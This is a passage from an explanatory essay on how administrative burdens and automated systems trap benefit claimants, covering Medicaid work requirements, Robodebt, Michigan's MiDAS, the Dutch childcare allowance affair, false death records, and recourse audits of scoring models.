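A state worker also wrongly told a blind parent with several serious illnesses that the requirement applied to her, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Drop in Child Medicaid and CHIP Enrollment* (2026). Expecting to lose her insurance, the parent made an appointment to have a port, a device under the skin for giving drugs, removed. She cancelled it after looking into the question further and learning that she was exempt. Callers were waiting an hour to get through. Nebraska had decided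 not to add staff for the new rules, and its governor imposed a hiring freeze in July, though the state budgeted $8.2 million for contractors over two years.

On 13 November the federal government announced that other states don't have to remove or refuse anyone under the rule until 1 July 2027, according to PBS News' *U.S. gives states another 6 months before they have to remove people* (2026). They have until 11 December to decide whether to enforce it from January anyway. Families USA's *Nebraska's Rushed Implementation of Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements* reports that Arkansas had already planned to run its new system from July 2026 without removing anyone until the law required it. A trial period like this would let a state count the people it would have removed and phone some of them to find out why they hadn't replied.

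### Is the bar on marketplace subsidies a lockout?

People who lose Medicaid can usually look for private insurance on the Affordable Care Act's marketplaces, where many buyers get a federal subsidy. Section 71119 of the 2025 law denies that subsidy to people who fail the work requirement. The law treats a person as eligible for Medicaid in any month when only the work requirement keeps her out, and people eligible for Medicaid can't get the subsidy.

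Because the test applies month by month, the bar ends when the person qualifies for Medicaid again, or when her income passes the Medicaid limit and she becomes eligible for a subsidy in the ordinary way. The law sets no waiting period like the one in Arkansas, and it requires states to tell people how to reapply. Nebraska DHHS also tells people in its outreach notice that they will need to reapply if they lose coverage.

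But re-enrolling can be harder than staying enrolled. An enrollee can rely on a qualifying month from any time since her last renewal, while an applicant has to show one to three consecutive qualifying months, depending on the state, immediately before she applies. A woman who worked full time last September and has been out of work since might lose her coverage in March because her payslips arrived late. Her work in September would have been enough to keep her insured, but it won't count on a new application. Unless she wins an appeal or the state agrees to look at the late payslips, she has to find work or qualify for an exemption before she can get coverage again.

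The bar also generally affects only people with incomes at or above the poverty line, about $1,330 a month for a single person, because poorer people don't qualify for subsidies anyway. A single person who earns $1,330 a month in wages makes more than twice the $580 that satisfies the work requirement, so if the bar applies to her, it is almost certainly because she didn't prove her earnings. Most of the others it affects have income from another source, such as a spouse's job.

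The people most likely to be trapped are those who are too ill to work but have no medical record that shows it. They should be exempt, but they may be unable to get insurance without proof of illness, or to pay for the appointment that would provide that proof without insurance. They can still claim the exemption if their state accepts their own signed statement. Nebraska has been lenient about this so far. *The New Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements Are Here* (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, 2026) reports that 29 of 43 states planned to accept such statements and only 5 had ruled them out. It also describes a federal policy of making states verify the statements, which the centre considers unlawful. If that policy prevails, some people will lose this way back to coverage without any change in the statute.

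### When the software is at fault

In the cases so far, the agency applied its rules correctly and the person did not complete a step. Eligibility software can put the same entry in the file even when the person has done nothing wrong.

In 2023 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services found such an error in about 30 states. Federal rules require a state to check each family member's eligibility separately and to renew anyone its data already show to be eligible. These states' systems treated the family as a unit, so if a mother didn't return a required form, her children lost coverage too, even when the state had all the information it needed about them. States had to restore coverage to nearly 500,000 people, many of them children. An auditor who looked at one of these files would have found an unreturned form and a closure, just as in a correct procedural denial.

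Tennessee's eligibility system, which the consulting firm Deloitte built, sometimes loaded the wrong data or put people in the wrong households. In August 2024, after a four-year lawsuit, a federal judge ruled that the state had unlawfully ended people's coverage. He wrote that poor and disabled residents should not need "luck, perseverance, and zealous lawyering" to get benefits the law gives them. Nebraska runs its own system, but NPR notes that most states use contractors. All of them are now adding a complicated set of exemptions to these systems.

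An AI administrator could catch some of these errors by comparing the stated reason for a closure with the data the agency held that day. A child should never lose coverage over a parent's form when the state has already confirmed that the child is eligible. The check is simple, but the administrator needs the underlying records as well as the reason code.

### The case for burdens

Checks keep out people who don't qualify, and taxpayers have a reasonable interest in that. Supporters of the Medicaid requirement expect it to save the federal government $325 billion over ten years. That figure doesn't by itself justify the requirement, because a state saves the same amount by removing an eligible person as an ineligible one.

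The economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 1982 that a nuisance can direct aid to those who need it most. If only hungry people will queue for an hour for a bag of groceries, the groceries go to them without the agency having to investigate anyone.

A field experiment in 400 Indonesian villages supports this. *Self-Targeting*, by Vivi Alatas, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues (2016), compared villages where people had to apply for a cash programme with villages where officials enrolled people automatically using the same asset test. The recipients were substantially poorer where people had to apply. Better-off villagers mostly stayed away because they expected to fail the test. Making it harder to apply, for instance by moving the sign-up site further away, did not improve targeting further.

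In *Take-Up and Targeting*, Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo (2019) found some support for the argument in the United States too. They studied about 30,000 elderly Pennsylvanians who probably qualified for SNAP but didn't receive it. Over nine months, 6 per cent of those who got no contact enrolled, compared with 11 per cent of those who received a letter telling them that they probably qualified and 18 per cent of those who were also offered help applying. Those who enrolled because of the letter or the help had higher incomes and were less sick than those who enrolled unaided. So the burden had been keeping out somewhat less needy people, although nearly all of them were still poor enough to qualify.

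By contrast, the office closures most affected people with little education and people with moderately severe conditions, and they kept out many who would have qualified. In Massachusetts, the extra step disproportionately excluded people who were young, healthy and poor. This directed help toward sicker people but away from poorer ones, so whether the targeting was good depends on whether need means illness or poverty.

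A burden tends to screen out the people who find it hardest to meet. A long queue deters people whose time is valuable, whereas a complicated form deters people who struggle with forms, who are often the people a programme is meant to help. Screening also works only if many people should be screened out and know it. The Indonesian programme had many such people. Arkansas had very few, because almost everyone already met the rule or was exempt, so its reporting requirement could have done little except remove eligible people.

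### Finding the step where people drop out

An agency can measure this kind of loss by recording how many people reached each step, how many completed it and what happened to the rest. An AI administrator could keep separate counts for people who have no internet access, who speak another language or who have moved recently.

The most informative number is how many people return after losing coverage. If someone loses coverage over a missing payslip and regains it two months later with the same job and pay, the payslip requirement screened out an eligible person. People who never return are harder to learn about, and the agency would have to call a random sample of them.

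Nebraska has been slow to publish the data that would reveal a problem. Federal enrolment figures for its expansion group arrive about six months late, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Tracking Nebraska Implementation of H.R. 1 Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements*. But the private insurers that manage these enrollees' care learn promptly who has left, and they know where each person lives and which doctors they used. With access to the insurers' records, an administrator could have noticed within days that a man with a new cancer diagnosis was no longer enrolled.

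### AI agents working for applicants

AI could also reduce the work by helping applicants directly. A language-model agent acting for Rosa could read the letter, explain that it applies to her, find the payslips in her email and fill in the form. The Pennsylvania experiment suggests that such help could raise enrolment, but trained people provided it there by telephone, and elderly applicants may not trust software with the same information.

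Early tools have mostly kept a trained person involved. In Los Angeles, the public-services company Nava and the non-profit Imagine LA have tried a chatbot that answers benefit questions for staff who help families apply. The staff can catch a wrong answer before it reaches the family. Other tools serve consumers directly. Fight Health Insurance, for example, drafts appeals against insurers' refusals. The quality of such services is uneven. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission made DoNotPay pay $193,000 over its claims for a "robot lawyer". The commission had alleged that the company never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer.

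An agent's mistakes matter a great deal because the applicant signs the form. If the agent misreads a payslip and enters weekly pay as monthly pay, Rosa may have to repay benefits or face an accusation of fraud. An agent also can't supply documents that don't exist, such as a diagnosis from a doctor she hasn't been able to see. People without a working phone are among those who most often fail at these steps, and they would be the last to get an agent.

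If agents work well, they could also overload the offices that process applications. Suppose an office can process 1,000 applications a month and agents push the number it receives to 1,200. The backlog grows by 200 a month, and after a year a new applicant waits more than two months. This is a forecast, but the office closures suggest that crowding alone can keep eligible people out. Some of the new applications would also come from people who would previously have stayed away because they assumed they didn't qualify, which would weaken the useful sorting seen in the Indonesian villages. But complete, legible applications take less time to process, so an office that spends most of its day chasing missing payslips might end up with a smaller backlog.

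Much would depend on how agencies responded. An agency that suspected automated claims might require everyone to appear in person with photo ID, which would most harm applicants who had never used an agent. A better response would be to stop asking for information the government already has. Fifteen states use verified income data from SNAP to enrol people in Medicaid or renew their coverage, according to KFF, and the same data can show that someone meets the work requirement. Rosa receives food assistance, so in a state that used those records fully, she might not have to fill in a form.

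## Penalties that remove the means of lifting them

Suppose Rosa's benefits agency decides that she under-reported her wages three years ago and owes it $2,000. She could clear herself with her old payslips or pay off the debt from her wages. But the payslips may no longer exist, or the penalty for late payment may make her lose her job. The agency may also label her a fraudster and bar her from the payment plan it offers to others. Or the false entry may spread to other agencies' files, where it would remain even after one office corrected it.

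### Proof that no longer exists: Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services pursued people for benefit debts through a scheme known as Robodebt. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's data often gave only a yearly total. The department divided that total evenly among the fortnights and treated the result as the person's actual income.

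A hypothetical student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work and claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Her wages of $13,000 average $500 a fortnight over the year. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above $150, averaging makes it look as if she was overpaid $175 in each of the 13 fortnights. She gets a bill for $2,275 that she does not owe.

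Income averaging works only for people whose pay hardly varies, and few recipients have such steady pay. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* puts the share with stable incomes at under 3 per cent for youth payments and 5 to 10 per cent for parenting payments.

The department had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. When the records didn't match, an officer would look at the file, contact the recipient and, if necessary, ask the employer for exact figures. Staff did this for about 20,000 files a year. Under Robodebt the department sent 20,000 letters a week, and recipients had to disprove the figure themselves. The Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), describes the change. People had to account for earnings from as long as five years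 before, although the department's own website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their employers had gone out of business. The department deliberately left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online. By late January 2017, 99,404 recipients, or 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

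The scheme later caught Deanna Amato, who had worked in a café and received a student payment for part of the 2011–12 tax year. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019), the department divided her $24,811 in wages by 366 days and multiplied by 14, which gave $949.05 a fortnight. It replaced the income she had reported with that figure, calculated a debt of $2,924.28 and added a penalty of $291.10. Its letters went to an address she had left in 2014. An officer left her two telephone messages on consecutive days and applied the averaged figures less than an hour after the second. The department then took her entire tax refund of $1,709.87, and she learned of the debt from her accountant almost five months later.

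Amato sued in June 2019. The next month the department used its legal powers to ask her employer and her bank for records, and the employer answered within a week. The records showed that the department had overpaid her by $1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid her by $486.64 across two others.

In Amato's case, the proof still existed, and the department could have obtained it within a week at any time. People whose employers had closed were in the worst position. Before sending the first letter, the department should have listed what evidence would answer it and checked whether each person could still get any of that evidence. The department also had a warning that took less work to get. In its 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people made contact at all, so it could expect to raise most debts against people who had not responded.

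The software had bugs, such as counting earnings twice when two versions of an employer's name didn't match, but its managers chose to use averaging. The law already required the use of actual fortnightly income. Government lawyers had pointed this out in 2014, and the proposal sent to Cabinet the next year didn't mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet submission, and the other had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission found no corrupt conduct by the four other people it investigated.

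Several tribunal members ruled on appeal that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. This changed only after Amato and another woman took the department to the Federal Court. In September 2019, the government's chief legal adviser said that averaged data could not support a debt without further evidence, and the minister ended the practice that November.

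By then the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The government refunded the money it had collected. In June 2026 the court approved a further $475 million in compensation, which about 125,000 people will share. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion.

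The compensation could have reduced recipients' means-tested benefits, because a lump sum can count as income. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* describes a plan, apparently made with this risk in mind, to exempt the payments from income tests and tax. OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records that parliament passed it in September.

#### When the evidence is gone and the debt is real

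Some people who can't produce proof did make an error. In a case unrelated to Robodebt, a casual worker at a grocery store mistakenly reported his pay after tax instead of before tax, as the rules required. The High Court of Australia's *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2026) explains that his employer's pay weeks ran from Monday to Sunday, while his benefit fortnights began on a Thursday. Years later, nobody could establish which fortnight some of the wages belonged to. In 2025 the Federal Court of Australia held that a decision-maker could not ignore income the worker was known to have received just because its date was uncertain. The High Court dismissed the worker's appeal in June 2026.

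Lost records should not always cancel a debt, because people would then have a reason to lose them. But the agency chooses when to ask for records, and the longer it waits, the fewer people still have them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a six-year limit on court proceedings to recover benefit debts, and no recovery while a person disputes a debt unless a law expressly allows it. Australia still has no such time limit, and The Lawyer Mag's *High Court clarifies income apportionment rules in youth allowance debt case* reports that Legal Aid NSW renewed the call for one after the High Court's ruling.

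### Debts that destroy the ability to pay

Many American states have suspended the driving licences of people who don't pay court fines. A woman who drives to work may then lose her job and the income she needs to pay the fine. If she drives anyway and the police stop her, she gets a new charge and fine. In a New Jersey survey published in 2007, 42 per cent of drivers who had lost their licences said they had lost a job as a result, and 45 per cent of those had been unable to find another. The survey relied on people's own accounts and included suspensions for reasons other than unpaid fines, such as dangerous driving.

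Tennessee revoked 146,211 driving licences for unpaid court debt in about four years and reinstated 10,750 of them, or 7 per cent, according to court records in *Thomas v. Haslam* (2018). Not all of the other drivers were trapped, because some had lost their licences only recently and some could have paid but chose not to. The judge struck down the law because it made no exception for people who couldn't pay. An appeals court later set that ruling aside as moot. In a separate case, it upheld a similar Michigan law, reasoning that a legislature could rationally expect suspension to encourage payment.

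The appeals court had a point that the threat of suspension may be enough to make people with money pay. But suspending the license of someone without money makes payment less likely. Just before a suspension, the agency should check whether the person can pay and whether they could still earn the money without a car. Where the statute requires suspension regardless, the fault is in the law, and a clerk or computer that applies it correctly will still trap people who need to drive to earn the money. More than twenty states have since ended or limited the practice.

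#### The Oklahoma County trial

Besides the loss of a licence, unpaid court debt can lead to jail in 47 of the 50 states, according to a study cited by the Council on Criminal Justice (2024). To find out what the debt itself does, researchers recruited 606 people in Oklahoma County who had public defenders and had been found guilty of misdemeanours (less serious crimes). They randomly chose 295 and cleared all the fines and fees they owed in the county, including debts from old cases. The other 311 owed an average of $1,141 for the latest case alone.

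*Criminalizing Poverty* (Pager, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) found that debt relief had made no measurable difference to new charges, convictions or jail bookings after a year. But after 44 months, *The long-term impact of debt relief for indigent defendants* (Bing, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) found that 65 per cent of the people still in debt had gone to jail at least once, compared with 55 per cent of those whose debts the researchers had cleared. In the indebted group, 46 per cent had received an arrest warrant in the original case, about 30 percentage points more than in the relief group.

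The debts' effect on jailing took 21 months to appear because the county's payment plans delayed arrest warrants for two years. An agency that followed people for only a year would have concluded that the debts had no such effect. A check of next states therefore has to cover at least as much time as the slowest penalty takes to apply.

Clearing the debts had no detectable effect on new charges, convictions or probation revocations, even at 44 months. The result supports neither the claim that court debt drives poor people to crime nor the claim that it deters them, but it doesn't rule out either effect. With about 300 people in each group, the margin of error on new charges is roughly 8 percentage points either way. A fifth of the relief group also didn't know about the relief, which makes the trial a weak test of deterrence. The trial cleared debts without changing the licence rules, so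 it can't isolate the effect of suspension.

The county collected very little. Over 44 months the indebted group paid an average of $137 towards the latest case, 12 per cent of what they owed, and 78 per cent of them had new debt added. Someone with no spare income has no way out of debt, warrants and jail, because jail leads back to debt.

In Oklahoma, a court imposing a fine or costs must hold a hearing on whether the defendant can pay immediately, according to Lawyers' Committee's *Enforcing Poverty*. That is the right point for a check. Yet the people in the trial, who had high rates of unemployment and homelessness, still left court owing more than $1,000 on average. The problem therefore seems to be more with how courts run these cases than with the written rule.

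#### Michigan's fourfold penalty

MiDAS, Michigan's unemployment-fraud system, combined Robodebt's method with a much larger penalty. It spread the wages an employer had reported for a quarter evenly across the weeks, so a person who had worked in January and claimed benefits in March could appear to have hidden earnings. The system sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person had stopped using when the claim ended, and treated failure to reply within ten days as grounds for a fraud finding.

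Michigan then charged a penalty of four times the overpayment, so someone accused of taking $1,000 owed $5,000 before interest. The state seized tax refunds and took money from wages, and some people filed for bankruptcy. In 2022 it agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

The check should have come when the deadline was missed. At that point the system had only the information that no answer had arrived, and someone who never saw the questionnaire would next face a fraud finding, an expired appeal period and a seized refund. The spreading formula was a software fault. Management was at fault for letting the software issue fraud findings without a human reading the file, and the legislature was responsible for the fourfold penalty.

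### A label that closes the remedies: the Dutch childcare affair

The Dutch tax office pays an allowance to parents who use childcare. For years it reclaimed the entire allowance from parents who couldn't account for part of their costs, an approach known as "all or nothing". In DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021), Bert Marseille, a professor of public administration, gave the example of a parent who has to repay €10,000 because they can't justify €10.

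Parents with debts of that size needed time to pay, and the tax office had two kinds of payment plan. The standard plan required a parent to repay everything in at most 24 monthly instalments. The personal plan let her pay what she could afford for 24 months. After that the office stopped actively collecting the rest, though for three more years it could still deduct it from tax refunds and back payments. A parent who owed €24,000 and could spare €100 a month would have to pay at least €1,000 a month under the standard plan. Under the personal plan, she would pay €2,400 in total before active collection stopped.

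The tax office refused the personal plan to anyone it had labelled as acting with "intent or gross negligence". *Onderzoeksrapport Grensbedragen O/GS en MSNP* (2021), by the Dutch government's auditors, Auditdienst Rijk, describes how the office used the size of the debt to decide whom to assess for the label. For 13 days in February 2016, the office skipped the assessment and applied the label to every childcare debt above €3,000 a year. About 990 people received the label in that period, roughly 920 of them without anyone considering what they had done.

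The two policies made each other worse. Reclaiming everything turned a small gap in the paperwork into a large debt. The size of the debt then raised suspicion of intent, and the label of intent took away the only repayment plan that a poor family owing that much could keep up with.

The next option was debt settlement. A Dutch debt counsellor can try to negotiate a settlement with creditors, and a person normally has to attempt this before asking a court for one. From March 2015, the tax office's software automatically refused to cooperate when debts exceeded certain limits, without an official assessing the grounds. The counsellor could ask for a review, but the family had to know that and act on it. In July 2018 the rules changed so that blame alone could no longer decide the matter, but nobody updated the software. The tax office later began re-examining about 400,000 of the letters.

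Before applying the label, an official needed only to ask how the parent would pay once it was in place. An earlier check, when the office decided to reclaim the whole allowance, would have prevented most of the large debts.

The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of the parliamentary committee that investigated the affair, blamed parliament for passing a rigid law with no hardship clause, the tax office for treating parents as a group, and the courts for enforcing the law more harshly than its text required. The highest administrative court abandoned the "all or nothing" approach in October 2019 under the same statute, which supports the committee's view that the law had never required it. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that a second inquiry criticised the court for continuing to approve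 the approach after its disastrous consequences were known. Software played a part, but mostly by carrying out decisions that officials and judges had made.

The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The Council of Europe's *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021) called the failings serious and systemic but noted that the country's safeguards eventually worked. Their work was incomplete when Leiden University published *Parents in Dutch child benefits affair penalised again* (2026), which reports that the tax office was still withholding documents that explain why it had labelled particular parents. Without those documents, it is hard for the parents to claim compensation.

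### A false record that spreads: living people listed as dead

The US Social Security Administration collects death reports from states, relatives, funeral homes and banks, and shares them with other agencies and companies. A wrong entry can therefore stop a living person's pension, health insurance and credit within weeks. In 2025, the agency wrongly listed Ned Johnson, an 82-year-old in Seattle, as dead. His bank took $5,201 from his account to return benefits paid since his supposed death, his monthly payments stopped, and he lost his Medicare coverage.

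Such errors are rare as a share of all deaths, but they can affect thousands of people a year. The agency's inspector general counted 36,657 living people whose details the agency had published in its death file between May 2007 and April 2010, or about 1,000 a month. In 2025 the agency said that fewer than one in 300 of the death reports it receives are wrong. It receives about three million reports a year, so that could still mean almost 10,000 people.

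A person wrongly recorded as dead has to visit a Social Security office with original, unexpired identification. The agency then corrects its record, restarts any benefits and issues a letter confirming that the death report was a mistake. The person has to show this letter to each bank, insurer, credit bureau and agency that received the false report, since any of them may still hold the old entry. For most people this is a miserable administrative burden that lasts weeks or months. Rosa, whose identity card has expired, would be trapped because she would need a valid card to prove she was alive and could not easily renew hers while the government's records listed her as dead.

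An accidental entry usually starts with a reporting or typing error. Data-sharing makes it worse because the false death report is passed on automatically, while the person has to get it corrected themselves. Each agency that receives a report should check it before stopping a payment. Waiting for confirmation of every death would delay about 300 correct closures for each mistake caught, and some money would go to people who had died. An AI administrator could instead look for signs of life after the reported date of death, such as a doctor's visit or a telephone call to the agency, and delay closure only in cases where it finds them.

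Some false entries are deliberate. In April 2025 the Associated Press reported that the government was listing more than 6,000 living immigrants as dead, to cut them off from work and benefits and push them to leave the country. Better data would not have prevented this, because the officials responsible knew what the entries would do to people and wanted that result.

### How a flagging model can feed on its own results

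When an agency uses a scoring model to choose whom to investigate, the results can become training data for the next model, which can make an accidental pattern permanent. Suppose 5 per cent of claimants in each of two districts were overpaid. The agency inspects 200 people in the north and 100 in the south, and finds 10 overpayments in the north and 5 in the south. If developers train the model on the number of overpayments found, the north will look twice as risky. The agency splits its next 300 inspections in the same proportion, finds 10 and 5 again, and concludes that the model works. If it instead carries out all 300 in the north, it will find 15 overpayments there and none in the south.

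A small real difference grows in the same way. Suppose the true error rates are 6 per cent in the north and 5 per cent in the south. The agency starts with equal inspections in each region, then divides them each year in proportion to the errors found the year before. The ratio of northern to southern inspections grows by 20 per cent a year. After ten years the north gets more than six times as many inspections as the south, though its error rate is only one percentage point higher.

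Dividing the finds by the number of inspections fixes the first example, since 10 out of 200 and 5 out of 100 are the same rate. It doesn't help with people the agency never inspects, because the model has no data on them. To cover them, the agency has to inspect some people at random and train the model on those results too.

Random selection isn't enough if the agency treats flagged people more harshly after selecting them. Suppose every claimant has a 95 per cent chance of producing any given document. Someone asked for two documents will fail to produce at least one of them about 10 per cent of the time, and someone asked for ten will fail about 40 per cent of the time. If the agency asks flagged people for ten documents and everyone else for two, and records an overpayment whenever at least one is missing, flagged people will be about four times as likely to have an overpayment recorded,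 even though they behave the same way as everyone else. The first step occurred at the Dutch tax office, where the auditors found that certain flags had led it to demand more documents from some of the parents in their sample.

Most of the fraud findings made by Michigan's MiDAS system were false, so a model trained on them would have learned mainly from innocent people's cases. It might have learned to identify people who don't answer letters. To avoid this, developers need to label "no reply" separately from "overpaid" in the training data, and compare flagged people with randomly chosen people who faced the same demands.

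When someone is flagged, the AI administrator should check what would happen to her next if she had done nothing wrong. She should be able to answer the questions, clear her name and have the result lower her score. If the score depends on things she can't change, she may clear her name every year and be flagged again the next. The next section covers this problem of fixed predictions. The fault lies partly with the software, which learns from the wrong outcomes, and partly with managers, who decide to inspect only the people the software picks.

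## Fixed predictions: when a scoring model leaves a person nothing to change

Suppose the scoring model keeps flagging Rosa, however often she clears her name. In the old cases that developers used to build the model, people of her age with a past investigation had more errors in their files. She can't change her age or undo the investigation, so nothing she does will lower her score enough to stop the flags, even though no rule requires that she always be a suspect.

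A flag that only prompts a few questions is a yearly nuisance for Rosa, but she is trapped if the score decides whether she gets aid. A lawyer could read every rule of the programme without finding that trap.

Most research on this problem concerns loans. Here x stands for the facts about a person that a model uses, which researchers call features, and f(x) is the model's prediction, where 1 is the outcome she wants and 0 is a refusal. Her action set, A(x), contains every change she could make to those features, including no change. Her reachable set contains every point x + a, where a is an action in A(x). These points cover only the model's inputs, whereas the case states defined earlier also include things like deadlines. She has recourse if f(x + a) = 1 for at least one action in A(x). If f(x + a) = 0 for all of them, the refusal is a fixed prediction.

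### How the most accurate model can shut people out

*Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) gives an invented example with 150 borrowers and two features. The best prediction for each combination of feature values is whatever most borrowers with that combination did.

| Applied before? | Aged 60 or over? | Repaid | Did not repay | Most accurate prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
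| No | No | 25 | 10 | Will repay |
| No | Yes | 25 | 11 | Will repay |
| Yes | No | 25 | 12 | Will repay |
| Yes | Yes | 15 | 27 | Will not repay |

The 42 people in the last row can't become first-time applicants or go back to being 59. Each person's reachable set contains only their current feature values. The model rejects all 42, including 15 who repay.

This model makes 48 mistakes. Approving the last row as well would raise the number to 60, so a developer who cares only about accuracy will choose the model that shuts these people out. A lender also sees repayments only from people it lends to, so once it uses the model it will collect no new evidence about the fifteen.

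People in the other rows can end up there too. A 62-year-old gets her first loan, but the model will refuse her second application and every one after that.

### Checking every point a person can reach

Kothari and colleagues call their test recourse verification. An auditor first writes down the limits on how features can change. Age can't fall, for example, and another year of account history also makes the person a year older. A solver finds the smallest change that obeys all the limits and adds the resulting point to a list. It then rules out that change and searches again, until no allowed change is left. The auditor runs the model on every point in the list and gives one of three answers:

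- Yes, the person has recourse, if the model approves at least one point.
- No, if the list is complete and the model refuses every point.
- Unknown, if the list is incomplete and the model has refused every point so far.

The auditor can stop at the first combination the model approves, but must check the whole list before concluding that no change would get the person approved. Like the obtainable-documents procedure, this one works forward from what the person has now. In that procedure an extra document never did any harm, but here a change can help in one combination and hurt in another, so the auditor has to try the combinations. The solver has less to do if it handles unrelated features separately. If three unrelated groups of features have 4, 5 and 6 possible settings, the solver has to find only 15 settings, but the auditor may still have to run the model on all 120 combinations.

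The list depends on the person and the limits but not on the model, so an agency comparing ten models can build it once. The auditor also doesn't need access to a model's inner workings, which helps when a vendor won't reveal them.

Sometimes the auditor can skip running the model. If the model wrongly refuses fewer repayers in a dataset than a person's reachable set contains, it must approve at least one point she can reach. In the example, the model wrongly refuses 15 repayers and the last row contains 15, so the guarantee doesn't apply, though it would with one fewer wrong refusal.

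### Results from three credit datasets

Kothari and colleagues applied the test to three public datasets and three common types of model. Logistic regression adds up weighted features, and XGBoost and random forests combine many decision trees. The table gives the percentage of refused applicants who had no recourse.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit (5,842 people) | 22.2 | 22.3 | 31.3 |
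| German credit (1,000 people) | 7.4 | 7.1 | 28.6 |
| Give Me Some Credit (120,268 people) | 15.6 | 16.5 | 0.2 |

On the home-equity data, XGBoost and the random forest were about equally accurate. Given one person who repaid and one who didn't, each model had almost a 79 per cent chance of ranking them correctly. A lender could therefore have reduced the share of people with no recourse by nine percentage points, without losing accuracy, by choosing XGBoost over the random forest.

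That doesn't make XGBoost the safe choice in general. On the largest dataset, the random forest left almost nobody without recourse, though it was less accurate there. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) reports that XGBoost, trained on the same home-equity data, left 53.1 per cent of refused applicants without recourse. Its figures for the other two models match the earlier ones exactly. Different settings probably explain the gap between the XGBoost results, so an agency would have to test the exact model it plans to use, and test it again after retraining.

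### Impossible advice

Other programs suggest a way out without checking whether one exists. Kothari and colleagues call a suggestion a loophole if it breaks the limits on what people can change. For example, a program might advise someone to owe money on three loans while having only two. The two programs they tested gave impossible advice to between 2.2 and 57.7 per cent of refused applicants, depending on the program, dataset and model.

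The loopholes arose because neither program could fully enforce limits that link several features. With only the simplest limits in place, one program suggested an action to 99.9 per cent of the home-equity applicants whom logistic regression had refused. For 95.5 per cent of the refused applicants, the suggested action was impossible. An agency that relied on such a program would wrongly conclude that almost all of them could change the decision.

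The programs also failed to find recourse for some people who had it. One program missed it for 21.1 per cent of the home-equity applicants refused by XGBoost. This mistake is easier to notice because the program displays an error message instead of bad advice.

The reasons in a refusal letter can mislead people in a similar way. American lenders must tell refused applicants the principal reasons, and many select them with SHAP or LIME, two methods that estimate how much each feature contributed to a score. But a feature can strongly affect the score even if the applicant can't get approved by changing it. On the home-equity data with logistic regression, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun found that 77 per cent of the SHAP explanations and 93 per cent of the LIME ones named no feature that the person could change by itself to get approved. A list of single features could have helped at most 41 per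 cent of those refused, because another 37 per cent had to change at least two features together and the remaining 22 per cent had no recourse.

A letter that names the right feature may still not tell the applicant how to change it. One applicant in the Give Me Some Credit data was using 99 per cent of their available credit. The model would approve them at 66 per cent, refuse them at 55 and approve them again at 50. Another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, could get the loan only by earning at least 581 less a month.

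### Groups that a model can never approve

Checking records one at a time covers only people already in the data. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (Lawless, Weng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called ReVer that covers every possible person within chosen limits. A region, or set of possible people, is confined if everyone in it has a fixed prediction and responsive if everyone in it has recourse. Many regions are neither.

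Suppose a model clears only claims that score at least 8 points. The things a claimant can change are worth at most 7 points, and being 25 or older adds another 4. Nobody under 25 can score more than 7, so "under 25" is a confined region, even if the agency has never had a claimant that young.

ReVer finds such proofs automatically. It looks for boxes, which are regions defined by a minimum and maximum value for each feature. By Farkas' lemma, if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of them produces a contradiction, such as 0 ≤ −1. ReVer searches for the largest box and the weights at the same time, so each box comes with a proof. It can then exclude that box and look for another.

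The method works only for linear models, which multiply each feature by a fixed weight and add up the results. These include logistic regression and the points-based score sheets that courts and hospitals use, but not XGBoost, random forests or language models. Lawless and colleagues expect the calculation for large collections of decision trees to be too big to solve without new algorithms.

For linear models, ReVer finds fixed predictions that an audit of individual records misses. Lawless and colleagues divided the home-equity applicants into 155 groups by characteristics they couldn't change. In 91.6 per cent of the groups, everyone in the training records had recourse. ReVer could prove that every possible member had recourse in only 54.2 per cent. In the 37.4 per cent that made up the difference, the audit had missed possible applicants with fixed predictions. Most of these applicants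 were hypothetical. Among applicants held back from training, only 1.9 per cent of the groups contained a real person with a fixed prediction whom the audit had missed. A model in daily use will score many more people than that test included, so more of these cases would turn up.

The team also checked a score sheet that Pennsylvania publishes for predicting whether offenders will reoffend. It has 37 features, and a score under 5 means low risk. Using only the score sheet and no data on offenders, ReVer found two groups, defined only by age and sex, that could never score as low-risk, whatever their criminal history. Lawless and colleagues give men aged 21 to 25 as an example of a confined region. *Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem for men under 21 and notes that it had persisted despite periodic outside audits.

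For the case closest to a public benefit, Lawless and colleagues cite a *Financial Times* report that a British model for allocating donated livers had ruled out young patients no matter how ill they were.

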